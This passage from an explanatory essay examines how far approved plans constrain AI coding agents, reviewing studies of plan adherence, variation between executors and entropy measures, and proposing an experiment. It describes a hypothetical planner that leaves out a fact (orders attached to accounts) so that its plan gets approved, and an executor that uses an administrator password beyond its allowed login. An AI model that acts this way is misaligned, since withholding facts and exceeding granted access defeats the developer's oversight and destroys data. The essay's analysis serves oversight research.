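2. She can give a fixed instruction, "save it on my laptop". That is one detail and costs one minute. It is wrong in the 10% of cases where the backup turns out to contain real customers' addresses, which shouldn't be on a laptop.
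3. She can give a conditional instruction, "save it on my laptop, or on the encrypted server if it contains real addresses". That is two actions and one condition, so it costs three minutes, and it is always right.

The best option depends on how much of her time a bad location would cost to put right. Each entry below adds the time spent on the instruction to the average time lost through mistakes:

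| Time to repair a mistake | Say nothing | Fixed instruction | Conditional instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | **0.6** | 1.2 | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 3 | **2** | 3 |
| 60 minutes | 18 | 7 | **3** |

With these numbers, she should leave the choice open if a mistake would waste less than 5 minutes, give the fixed instruction if it would waste between 5 and 20, and spell out the condition if it would waste more. One sensible plan can contain all three, since mistakes on some choices waste more time than mistakes on others.

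The best option also depends on how often exceptions occur and how well the executor chooses. If the exceptional case occurs 30% of the time instead of 10%, the fixed instruction is wrong as often as the unguided executor and takes an extra minute, so it is never the best option. Rules without conditions are therefore better suited to predictable work. If the executor chooses badly only 5% of the time, giving no instruction is better than the fixed instruction at every level of damage, and better than the conditional one until a mistake wastes an hour. It is therefore reasonable to write less for a better executor. This gives the critic some support, since people who trust their executors more will sensibly leave more to them.

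The calculation changes again if the executor can ask. In *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship*, Battigalli and Maggi (2008) let the parties interact repeatedly and write a contract at any point, at a cost proportional to its detail. They can cover a contingency in advance or wait and contract when it arises. If a question from the executor takes five minutes of the developer's time and the exceptional case occurs in one run out of ten, waiting takes her half a minute per run on average. For a single clear-out, that is much less than the two extra minutes needed for the conditional instruction. If she reuses the plan every month, the instruction makes up for those two minutes after four runs. Waiting works only if the executor recognises the exceptional case and asks.

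Language models make it easier to spell out a plan in detail, but they don't remove all the reasons for leaving choices open. AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract*, a commentary from an American think tank, suggests that models could in theory lower the cost of drafting contract clauses and working out contingencies. But a developer approving a plan also has to read the text and decide whether she agrees with it. A model can write fifty conditions in a few seconds, but if she skims them, she saves time only by skipping part of the review.

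### What approval means for different gaps

The developer can make this calculation only for choices she has thought of. A plan may also leave a choice open because nobody thought of it, or because the planner thought of it and preferred not to mention it. The approved text can be identical in all these cases, but the approval means something different in each.

When the developer leaves a gap in the plan on purpose, approving the plan delegates that choice to the executor. If she knew the backup's location was open, she has little reason to complain when the executor picks a private folder she wouldn't have picked herself. But she hasn't agreed to every location, such as a public website, which she never had in mind. Law and custom commonly supply such limits without anyone writing them down.

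A choice may be left open because nobody noticed that the agent's login also opens the production database. The developer didn't know there was a decision to make, so her approval neither delegated it nor ruled anything out, and it would be a mistake for the executor or a later investigator to treat that approval as consent. The question may first come up during the work, when only the executor is there to notice it. Reading the plan more carefully might not have helped the developer, because the plan didn't mention that the login opened the database.

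The planner may also leave a gap for its own benefit. Suppose it finds that 300 of the closed accounts have orders attached, and that deleting the accounts would delete the orders too. Mentioning this might lead the developer to ask questions or reject the plan, so the planner writes only "delete them". This wouldn't require an elaborate scheme. One hypothesis is that training that rewarded plans people approved also taught the planner to leave out whatever makes people hesitate. The developer's approval then means less than it appears to, because the planner withheld a fact that would have changed her answer. If the same model also executes the plan, it has in effect left itself the choice of what to do about the orders.

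The developer can't tell these gaps apart by rereading the plan, but a record of the planner's exploration might help. If the planner ran a query that returned those 300 accounts with orders attached but left them out of the plan, it probably came across the problem. The omission could still be innocent, since a short plan leaves out most of what the planner read.

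## Do AI agents follow the steps a plan does state?

Approving a plan means little if the agent ignores the approved steps, even if the plan leaves few choices open. In most agents, nothing forces the model to follow those steps. The plan is part of the text the model reads, and the model chooses each action based on everything it has read so far. Late in a long task, most of that text is file contents and error messages.

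Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured how closely agents follow such a plan. They used SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model work on a software project, and gave it real bug reports from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They collected 21,120 trajectories, or records of what the agent did in a run, across four models and eight versions of the plan. The standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests.

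### How to score a run against a plan

Liu and colleagues label each action by the phase it belongs to and calculate three measures:

- **Phase compliance** is the share of the plan's phases that occur at least once in the run.
- **Order compliance** looks at when each phase first occurs. It is the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
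- **Phase fidelity** is the number of phases in the plan, divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together. It falls when the run contains kinds of action the plan doesn't mention.

The overall score is their geometric mean, the cube root of the three measures multiplied together.

In one of their example runs, the agent starts writing a test at step 1, first looks at the relevant code at step 5, edits it at step 8 and validates the edit at step 10. The plan puts looking at the code before writing the test, so the first occurrences, in the plan's order, are 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing sequence is 1, 8, 10, so order compliance is 3/4. All four phases occur, so phase compliance is 1. If no action fell outside the four phases, fidelity is also 1, and the overall score is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91, although the run didn't fix the bug.

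Another agent reads some files, edits one and submits the result without testing anything. Phase compliance is 0.5. Order compliance is also 0.5, because a skipped phase counts as out of place, so each omission is counted twice. Fidelity is 1, and the overall score is about 0.63, which is high for an agent that skipped half the plan.

### What the four models did

The models departed from the standard plan in different ways, and DeepSeek-R1 followed it least. Devstral-small, a small coding model, went through the phases in order but added other actions, such as running the project's existing tests. GPT-5 mini also ran those tests but usually skipped reproducing the bug, especially when the bug was easy. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the four phases, with a fidelity of 0.99, but often omitted phases or did them in the wrong order.

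A high score doesn't prove that the model followed the plan, since it may have done the same thing without one. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, most of Devstral's runs still went through the four phases in order, presumably because it had learned that routine in training. A plan with an unusual order is a better test. When Devstral was told to patch the code before writing the reproduction test, it kept writing the test first. Its order compliance was 0.75 in the runs that fixed the bug and 0.71 in the others. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to the patch as instructed, but it tended to skip reproduction anyway. An approver who changes the usual order for a local reason is giving the kind of instruction that Devstral didn't follow.

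Removing the plan lowered the success rate of all four models. The drop was small for Devstral and GPT-5 mini but large for the DeepSeek models, particularly R1, even though these two had followed the plan less closely. A plan can evidently help a model that doesn't follow it very well. Each model also fixed between 11 and 34 bugs only when it had no plan, though far fewer of these remained after the researchers accounted for random variation between runs. In the cases they inspected, the plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, and the model then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test.

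Devstral and GPT-5 mini did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. When the plan left out reproducing the bug, they reproduced it less often and fixed fewer bugs. They seem to have taken the omission partly as an instruction not to reproduce it. DeepSeek-R1 also did much worse, but in 349 cases it produced malformed commands that the program couldn't run, so its results are weak evidence about plans.

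Repeating the standard plan every five steps improved the success rate of all four models. It raised DeepSeek-V3's compliance with the plan but left compliance about the same for the other three. This fits the idea that a plan has less influence as more text follows it, and a reminder is easy to add.

On SWE-bench Pro, whose bugs are harder and less likely to have appeared in the models' training data, compliance was about 13% lower on average. This figure comes from only 31 bugs, because the models solved so few of the 266 Python problems that Liu and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had fixed with the standard plan. They suggest that the agents spent most of their effort on repeated reading and editing and often did not reach validation.

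### Showing the executor a plan and enforcing it

Every bug in these experiments came with the same general plan. People who approve plans usually see one written for the task at hand, which is closer to what Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested. Their model first chose a type of plan and wrote one for the task. In one condition, it then worked through an ordinary loop of thinking, acting and observing, with the plan in view. In another, the surrounding program decided which step came next, using an executor built for that type of plan:

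- A *predefined* executor follows a fixed list of steps and never revises it.
- A *sequential* executor does one step at a time and may rewrite the remaining steps after seeing the result.
- A *hierarchical* executor divides the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers.
- A *search* executor writes up to four plans, runs each from a fresh start, and has a judge model pick the best result.

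The tasks came from ALFWorld (household chores in a simulated home), Mind2Web and WebArena (both about using websites), and SWE-bench Verified. When the plan was only shown to the model, the researchers counted its structure as kept if the run contained every step they could check, in the declared order. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, as a range across the three models:

| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
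|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27 | 53–92 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | 28–45 | 62–73 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 | 4–11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25 | 33–48 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 | 0–4 |
| WebArena | 42–68 | 66–85 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 | 5–33 |

The abstract gives the share as 22–45%, but this range leaves out WebArena, where agents did better than on the other three benchmarks. It also leaves out a lower result from one of those three: on SWE-bench, the Gemma model kept the structure of only 12% of its plans. With these results included, the range is 12–68%. Oota and colleagues attribute WebArena's higher figures to its short plans, which they say average 3.3 to 3.8 steps, but their own table shows averages of 5.1 to 6.7 steps, no shorter than on SWE-bench. WebArena also has the highest figures at every plan length from four steps up, so something else about its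 tasks probably makes these plans easier to keep to.

Agents are bound to do worse on long plans when a test requires them to follow every step, because each extra step is another chance to fail. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 fully followed 73% of plans with fewer than four steps. If those plans all had three steps and every step were equally easy to follow, it should have fully followed about 39% of nine-step plans (0.73 cubed), but it did so for only 10% of plans with eight to ten steps. Longer plans probably belong to harder tasks, and agents did especially badly on hierarchical plans, which are often long. The agents also had at most 24 actions per task, so some may have run out before they reached the last step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that language models will make execution mistakes over a long task even if their plan and knowledge are perfect.

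It is also hard to tell whether a run followed its plan. Two people independently judged 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71 of them, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The automatic check agreed with each of them about equally well, at 0.31 and 0.34. Liu and colleagues' labels had almost perfect agreement, at 0.99 on a similar scale, but their annotators only had to identify the kind of action. The percentages in the table are therefore rough, and an approver and an investigator could easily disagree about whether an executor had kept to the plan.

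### Does enforcement make agents more successful?

Oota and colleagues report that enforcing the plan's structure raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench. These are results for DeepSeek-V4 with whichever of the four executors turned out best on each benchmark. Its other results are more modest (all figures are percentages of tasks solved):

| Benchmark | Plan only shown | Fixed plan enforced | Model's chosen type enforced | Best type enforced |
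|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 48 | 56 | 72 | 92 (search) |
| Mind2Web | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36 | 37 | 42 | 44 (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 47 | 37 | 46 | 58 (search) |

The fixed plan most resembles the plans people approve in coding tools, because its steps stay the same after approval. Enforcing it helped DeepSeek-V4 only a little on three benchmarks and hurt it on WebArena. Gemma gained much more on ALFWorld, going from 15% to 52%, so weaker models may benefit more from enforcement.

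The search executor makes several attempts at each task, but this doesn't fully explain its lead. On ALFWorld, three ordinary runs without a plan, with the same judge choosing among them, solved 53% of tasks, compared with 92% for the search executor. Search is still a poor model for approved work on real systems, because it carries out several plans in full and resets the environment between them. A developer can't let an agent try three ways of deleting accounts and then keep the best result, unless she gives it disposable copies of the database.

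Enforcing the order of the steps doesn't ensure that the executor finishes them either. With a fixed plan, the executor completed every step in 54–73% of ALFWorld tasks, 3–9% of Mind2Web tasks and about 1% of SWE-bench tasks. The sequential executor completed all its steps on ALFWorld, probably because it could revise the remaining steps and the score used the latest version of the plan. The developer would have approved an earlier version, and wouldn't have seen the completed one unless the executor showed it to her.

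Oota and colleagues also had a separate model rate each plan's quality from the goal, the available tools and the text of the plan, which is roughly the information an approver has. On ALFWorld, these ratings were almost unrelated to whether the agent succeeded, with correlations no larger than 0.18. A human expert might judge plans better than that model did.

### How serious are the deviations?

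Neither experiment measures how much harm an agent does by departing from its plan. A missed step can be trivial, as when an agent finds the mug on the counter and never opens the cupboard, or serious, as with the missing backup in the developer's plan.

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, where GPA stands for goal, plan and action. Their framework uses a separate language-model judge for each of several ways an agent can fail. The plan adherence judge checks whether the agent's actions match each step of its stated plan, or of a revised plan if the agent made one. They tested it on recorded runs of a research agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web. Human annotators had already marked errors in the runs and rated their impact.

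Annotators marked 65 failures of plan adherence in the 59 test runs and rated 52 of them as high-impact. Impact here means damage to the agent's work on the question, so the ratings are only a rough guide to safety. They do suggest that deviations from the plan often harm that work, at least among the deviations annotators thought worth marking.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, caught 89% of the 65 errors the annotators had marked, but only 52% of its flags matched one of those errors. Jia and colleagues point out that the annotators had missed some real errors, so the judge's true precision is probably higher. Its scores for whole runs were more reliable. They matched human scores in 86% of runs on a three-level scale, and their correlation with human scores on the original four-level scale was 0.92. Five repeated runs of the judge also agreed well with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha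 of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. One person produced the human scores and another checked them, so these figures don't show how closely two people working independently would have agreed.

A judge like this could help a person decide which runs to inspect, if they can tolerate many false alarms. It also needs a visible plan, so Jia and colleagues didn't use it on their two other sets of runs, where the agents hadn't recorded one explicitly.

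The earlier risk calculation assumed that an executor deviates in 2% of runs. Suppose instead that it deviates in 60%, which is within the range Oota and colleagues found if every broken structure counts as a deviation. If half of the deviations end unacceptably and the executor fills gaps unacceptably in 10% of the runs where it complies, the total risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50% = 34%. Perfect obedience would reduce it to 10%, so improving adherence would be well worth the effort. But if only 5% of deviations end unacceptably, the total is 7%, and this executor is safer than one that always obeys. The benefit of better adherence therefore depends heavily on which steps the executor breaks.

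### What a perfect score leaves out

These measures cover only the steps the plan states. Suppose someone treats the five steps of the developer's database plan as phases and uses Liu and colleagues' method to score two executors of the plan.

One is the reckless executor from the original example, which uses the administrator's password and deletes the orders in its way. It still only finds, backs up, deletes, tests and reports, in the right order, so its score is 1. The other uses the narrow login and stops to ask the developer about a blocked deletion. If asking counts as a sixth kind of action, its fidelity is 5/6 and its overall score is about 0.94. The careful executor scores lower because a sensible question reduces fidelity as much as any other unplanned kind of action. Fidelity also doesn't depend on how often something happens, so one unplanned change to a configuration file lowers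 the score as much as a hundred.

Oota and colleagues' check, by contrast, ignores unplanned actions. An agent passes if it carries out the planned steps in order, whatever else it does between them. The researchers chose this deliberately, and it is reasonable for household chores, where fetching a mug may mean looking in several places. In the database example, though, an agent could delete the orders after the backup and before the report and still pass. The researchers acknowledge that keeping a plan's structure doesn't make the individual actions correct.

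A run can therefore score perfectly even if most of its choices were not in the plan. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Devstral's runs averaged 86 distinct actions under the standard plan, which named four phases. The scores measure how well the agents covered those phases, but indicate hardly anything about which files the agents changed or whether the changes were safe.

### Would stronger models do better?

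Both studies used fairly small or older models. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini, Devstral-small, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and the two DeepSeek models were well behind the leading models by the time the study appeared. Oota and colleagues used newer models from 2026, but chose DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B rather than the largest systems available. Neither study included a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Stronger models may well follow plans better, but these experiments didn't test that, and more capable models might also be more likely to override steps that seem unnecessary.

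Some evidence exists on commercial coding agents, but it concerns standing instructions rather than plans. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compares the files in which programmers tell agents how to work on a project with the changes that Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex submitted. Average compliance was 59.8%. The agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time the instructions applied, and never followed 37.3%. Agents might follow a plan more closely because it is short, recent and specific to the task. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but it also uses a project's general rules rather than a plan.

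*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a classification of six ways in which the software around a model can execute something other than what a person approved. A better model wouldn't fix these faults. The paper also cites an experiment with Claude Code and Codex. In 320 runs, when nobody corrected them, 90.1% of their choices followed an out-of-date instruction file rather than the actual code. An agent that followed an approved plan just as closely could do the wrong thing if the project had changed since the approval.

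## How much behaviour does an approved plan leave undetermined?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much behaviour an approved plan leaves undetermined. Adherence scores cover only the steps a plan states, and researchers who study the choices left open to agents have mostly given them a question or a request rather than an approved plan. Their work still suggests several ways to measure this, though each misses something.

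### Actions that belong to no step

One possible measure is the share of the executor's state-changing actions that nobody can trace to a step of the plan. A state-changing action alters something outside the executor, such as a file, a database record or somebody's inbox. Anyone with a full log of the run could calculate this share, although two people might disagree about how to classify some of the actions.

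Counting the actions that a plan doesn't clearly cover can be badly misleading. Suppose two executors run the developer's database plan, and each takes 45 actions that clearly belong to it: one backup, 43 deletions and one report. The first executor also creates four temporary files and switches off the rule that protects orders, so the deletions also remove the attached orders. The second leaves the rule on but creates 100 temporary files. The second run looks much worse by count, with 100 extra actions against five, even though only the first deleted any orders.

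An investigator could instead weight each action by the harm it does or by how hard it is to reverse. Suppose undoing a planned action takes one minute, a temporary file costs nobody any time, and recovering the orders takes 500 minutes:

| Run | Unplanned actions | Share by count | Share by minutes to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches off the rule | 5 of 50 | 10% | 92% |
| Creates 100 temporary files | 100 of 145 | 69% | 0% |

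The weighted share ranks the two runs correctly, but someone has to estimate the harm, and the estimate depends on the situation. The orders take 500 minutes to recover if last week's backup includes them, and otherwise they are permanently lost.

Neither version detects choices about how to carry out a planned step. All 43 deletions trace to the step "delete them", whether the executor uses its own login or the administrator's password, and whether it chooses what to delete by the status field or the last login date. The lookup in production doesn't count either, because it changes nothing.

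### The spread between executors

Another way to measure this is to give one plan to several executors and compare the results. This reveals some of the choices that the action count misses. For example, executors that define "closed" differently leave different accounts in the database.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) made this kind of comparison on a large scale, using research questions instead of a plan. They gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data on one stock-market fund and asked six questions about it, such as whether trading volume had risen. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model ran 100 of the agents, and its Opus 4.6 ran the other 50. Each agent worked in isolation because some agents in earlier trial runs had found and copied others' results.

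On trading volume, the choice between measuring in dollars and counting shares explained 95% of the variance in the estimates. Agents that used dollars typically found that volume had risen by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it had fallen by 4.6%. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that had made the same choice it spanned no more than 0.25 points.

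An analysis like this involves dozens of choices, so counting the open ones would be almost no help in predicting how far apart the answers could be. If the instructions had specified dollars or shares, the agents would have nearly agreed even with every other choice left open. But for three of the six questions, no single choice explained more than 21% of the variance.

The spread also depends on which result someone compares. If one executor used the narrow login and another used the administrator's password, they could still leave identical databases, and comparing the databases would not reveal the difference in access.

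### Splitting the uncertainty with entropy

Entropy measures how hard a choice is to predict, in bits. If option a comes up with probability p(a), the entropy is −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), summed over all the options. A choice that always goes the same way has 0 bits of entropy, an even split between two options has 1 bit, and an even split among four has 2 bits.

Let A be the executor's action, P the plan and E the executor. Then:

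H(A|P) = I(A;E|P) + H(A|P,E)

H(A|P) is how unpredictable the action is to someone who knows the plan but not which executor will run it. H(A|P,E) is how unpredictable it is to someone who knows both. The difference between them, the mutual information I(A;E|P), measures how much the action depends on which executor runs the plan. This relationship holds by definition for any plan and any set of executors.

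Suppose the plan doesn't define "closed", and the developer is equally likely to use executor X or executor Y. Each goes either by the status field or by the closing date:

| How often X and Y use the status field | H(A\|P) | I(A;E\|P) | H(A\|P,E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X always, Y never | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X 90%, Y 10% | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| X 50%, Y 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X always, Y always | 0 | 0 | 0 |

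When X always uses the status field and Y never does, the whole bit of uncertainty comes from which executor runs the plan. Someone who tested only X, ten times, would see the same choice every time and might conclude that the plan had settled it. Someone who tested only Y might conclude the same about the opposite choice. Repeated runs of one executor measure only H(A|P,E), which is zero here even though the plan left the choice entirely to the executor.

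Gao and Xiao's agents came close to this when they had to choose a measure of market efficiency. All of the Opus agents used variance ratios, while 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation. If the other Sonnet agents all used variance ratios, the entropy of the choice was 0.98 bits, with 0.61 coming from the difference between models and 0.37 from variation among the Sonnet agents. The measured entropy would have been zero if only Opus agents had been run.

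### What counts as one executor?

The split between the two terms depends on how finely someone distinguishes executors. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) ran nearly 5,000 automated analyses on three datasets, with four models and five "personas", or sets of instructions about the analyst's attitude. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical persona and the one keenest on confirmation, whose instructions openly encouraged fishing for a positive result. The share differed much less between personas whose instructions merely called the hypothesis plausible or implausible. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) also found that changing the persona was enough to make agents report opposing conclusions from the same data.

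It therefore makes sense to treat a model with different standing instructions as a different executor. Otherwise, the differences between personas look like random variation within one executor.

An executor can also be defined in too much detail. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain why runs vary. A model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, and a small difference early on can lead to a different action later. The provider's servers can also alter the probabilities slightly, and a live database may return something new. Fixing all of these, including the random numbers, would make every run identical and H(A|P,E) zero. For a developer, it is probably more useful to define the executor as whatever she can choose and keep the same, such as the model, its instructions and its tools.

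The result also depends on the mix of executors. If the developer uses X in 99 runs out of 100, the 1 bit in the top row of the table falls to 0.08 bits. When Gao and Xiao repeated their first stage with 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Someone who tested only Codex would have thought the choice was almost settled.

A deviation from the plan also adds to the entropy, because H(A|P) covers everything an executor does under the plan. An executor that sometimes skips the backup is less predictable, even though the plan specified the backup. To measure only what the plan leaves undetermined, one would have to exclude those runs or count them separately.

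Entropy doesn't measure harm, either. An even choice between two harmless file names has 1 bit of entropy, while a 1% chance of deleting the orders has only 0.08 bits. But if deleting the orders causes 500 minutes of damage, that 1% chance amounts to an average of 5 minutes of damage per run, while the choice of file name causes none.

Two measures with similar names can also track different quantities. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) defines "action entropy" by how varied an agent's kinds of action are, and "trajectory entropy" by how varied its whole sequences of steps are. In one constructed example, an agent that always takes the same two steps has an action entropy of 1 bit but a trajectory entropy of 0. Trajectory entropy is closer to what an approver would want to know, but Arigbabu doesn't separate variation between executors from variation within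 a single executor. Arigbabu also warns that neither high nor low entropy is good in itself.

### How much does one executor vary?

Most studies of variation repeat identical runs, so they estimate something like H(A|P,E). In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran each of six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same input.

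The models used much the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. The arguments (the details passed to each tool) were less consistent, at 0.69. On deliberately vague requests, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, the consistency of the arguments was 0.52, compared with 0.72 on the other tasks.

This is awkward for plan approval, because most of what a plan like the developer's leaves open is details of this kind. Yagubyan found no significant link between variation in the arguments and failure, and much of the variation was harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. But the scoring checked only for the necessary tools, a few key arguments and a complete answer, so it would have missed most of the side effects that worry an approver.

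Mehta's *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 research questions and found an average of between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per question. Models were right 82–87% of the time on questions where they used at most two sequences, and 41–65% of the time where they used four or more. Variation is therefore a useful sign that an answer may be wrong, though part of the gap exists because some questions are harder than others.

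An agent that behaves consistently can still be wrong. For 5.5–10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent used at most two sequences of actions and still gave the wrong answer in most of its runs. These cases made up 61% of the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent of the four models, so a developer who looked for errors by checking whether repeated runs differed would have missed most of them.

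### When every executor makes the same choice

The last row of the entropy table, where X and Y always agree, is ambiguous. The plan may have determined the choice, or it may have left the choice open and both executors happened to choose the same way.

Coding agents often agree like this. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four agents, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, to add a function to a small web application. They studied six details that the task left open, such as whether to return an ID as a number or as text, and their hidden tests accepted either answer. When the project contained no similar code, all four agents preferred the same option for each detail and chose it in 359 of 360 runs, so the entropy was almost zero.

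Zhu and colleagues then put six similar functions into the project, all written the opposite way, and the agents followed that code in 359 of 360 runs. They were partly obeying an instruction, because the task told them to follow the conventions of the existing code. But nobody could have predicted the outcome from the instruction alone. In one test, moving two examples to different files raised the number of runs in which an agent copied them from 0 of 15 to 15 of 15. A developer who approved such a task would have had to study the project to know what she had approved.

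There is less evidence on bigger choices, such as which outside library an agent uses. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents mostly followed the usual practice in each programming language. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) is a plan for a study that will measure how often agents pick the most popular library when nobody names one, and whether two coding tools pick the same one.

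One can test whether a text controls behaviour or merely agrees with it by changing the text and seeing whether the behaviour changes. In a further experiment, Zhu and colleagues wrote all the existing code one way and wanted the new function written the other way. Without guidance, the agents never wrote it the other way in 60 runs. With a written rule that took priority over the existing code, they did so successfully in 59 of 60. The rule controlled the choice, so a plan without it leaves the choice to the executor and the project, even if the result is predictable.

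The same test shows that some written requirements have little effect. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products). They wrote prompts that each stated ten of a task's requirements, then checked how often models met the stated and the unstated ones. Leaving a requirement out lowered the success rate by 22.6% on average, but in 41.1% of cases the model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. For requirements taken from prompts that developers had written, the figure was 65.2%, so many of the requirements developers write may describe things the model would do anyway.

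The models reliably met 22.9% of the unstated requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather, compared with 70.7% of requirements about format. Instructions for handling surprises also apply only in certain circumstances, so a plan that omits what to do if a deletion is blocked is probably riskier than one that omits the layout of the report.

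Updating a model can also change its defaults. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. When a requirement was unstated, the rate at which models met it fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of comparisons, almost twice as often as when it was stated. After one minor update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim, unless the prompt asked for it. These models are now old, and they wrote single replies instead of acting on a system. But a similar update to a coding agent could change how it carries out a plan that the developer approved before the update and reuses after it.

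### How much does the approver put into the plan?

We can also avoid mistaking agreement for control by counting the options the plan allows, regardless of what executors would choose. The four open choices in the database example gave 72 combinations, or log₂ 72 ≈ 6.2 bits. The developer would accept four of those combinations, so she would have to supply another log₂ (72/4) ≈ 4.2 bits to rule out the rest. The count doesn't vary with the executor, but it depends on which options someone thought to list. For example, adding ten absurd backup locations would raise the count without making the plan more dangerous.

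A comment on Drexler's open-agency post contains a better-known type of estimate, also in bits. The commenter supposed that people could read at most four billion proposals. If all were equally likely to be chosen, choosing one would convey log₂ of four billion, or about 32 bits (four bytes). A proposal for an advanced task would hold at least kilobytes, so almost all of its content would come from the planner. The commenter therefore thought selection contributed little, and suggested giving feedback on pairs of drafts instead. Each comparison conveys one bit, so four billion drafts would yield two billion bits.

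A developer who only says yes or no to a single plan conveys at most one bit of information. If she rejects 39% of plans, the rate Anthropic reported for Claude Code, each answer conveys about 0.96 bits on average. She contributes more if she edits the plan or writes the original request carefully.

These figures measure how much the approver contributes to the plan, not how much the plan leaves open. If the developer wrote "clear out the old test accounts" herself, every word would be hers, but the executor would still have to settle almost everything. If the planner instead wrote a script naming every account and every command, and she approved it with one click, she would contribute no more than one bit, but the executor would have almost nothing left to decide. The 32-bit estimate is a reason to worry about the planner's influence over the plan, but it has no bearing on how much the executor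 decides afterwards.

### An experiment on approved plans

Bertran and colleagues came closest to measuring how much a written plan leaves open. They had AI agents repeat one human team's analysis, from a study of whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The agents worked from the team's written account but could depart from it where they thought this justified. Their estimates clustered around the human team's, and the choices the team hadn't documented didn't change the conclusion. This is good evidence that a short specification can sometimes settle the choices that matter. But the researchers tested only one specification, written after the analysis was finished, and the football study's findings were probably in the models' training data. They also compared estimates, which would not show what else an agent did to the computer along the way.

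*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which one executor carried out the plans of four different planners in the board game Risk. The planners did about equally well over 32 games, although results had differed widely when each provider's model both planned and acted. This suggests that execution accounted for much of the earlier gap, but 32 games are too few to rule out moderate differences between the planners. Testing how much behaviour a plan leaves undetermined would require giving the same plan to different executors.

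Such an experiment could go as follows:

1. Collect 50 plans that developers approved in their own work, each with a copy of the project as it was at the time.
2. Have five executors run each plan ten times, every time on a fresh and isolated copy. Log all state changes, the credentials used and anything read outside the project.
3. Set aside the deviations, and record how each remaining run settled each open choice.
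4. Show the developer the different ways in which the executors settled each choice. Ask which ones she would have accepted, how much harm the others would do, and whether she had known that the choice was open.
5. Repeat the runs with the developer's original request but no plan, to see how much the plan had settled.

The developer's answers matter most because they would give an estimate of q, the probability that an executor which complies with the plan still does something she wouldn't accept. q can't be estimated from the entropy figures. Gao and Xiao paid $1,558 for 450 agent runs, and at the same price per run the computing for the 5,000 runs here would cost about $17,000. The developers' time could easily cost more.

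Coding the choices by hand in step 3 would be tedious, but applying the entropy formula to the raw logs would give meaningless results. A coding agent takes so many small actions that all 50 runs of a plan would probably differ somewhere. The formula would then give log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits in total and log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits within each executor. The remaining 2.3 bits would seem to depend on the executor, even if all five executors were identical.

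Ten runs are also too few to find rare mistakes. If an executor uses the administrator's password in 1% of its runs, there is about a 90% chance that it won't do so in any of ten runs. A tester would need about 300 runs without seeing it happen to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. For the most harmful choices, it would be more efficient to create situations where the executor might make them, for example by leaving the password in the project and preventing the narrow login from completing a deletion.

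## What do executors do where the plan is silent?

One published experiment comes fairly close to the test just described, although it used short instructions instead of approved plans. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents routine software operations tasks, such as deleting stale code branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. For each task, their benchmark, UnderspecBench, keeps the system the agent works on the same and changes only the wording of the request, which includes more or less of the information an agent would need.

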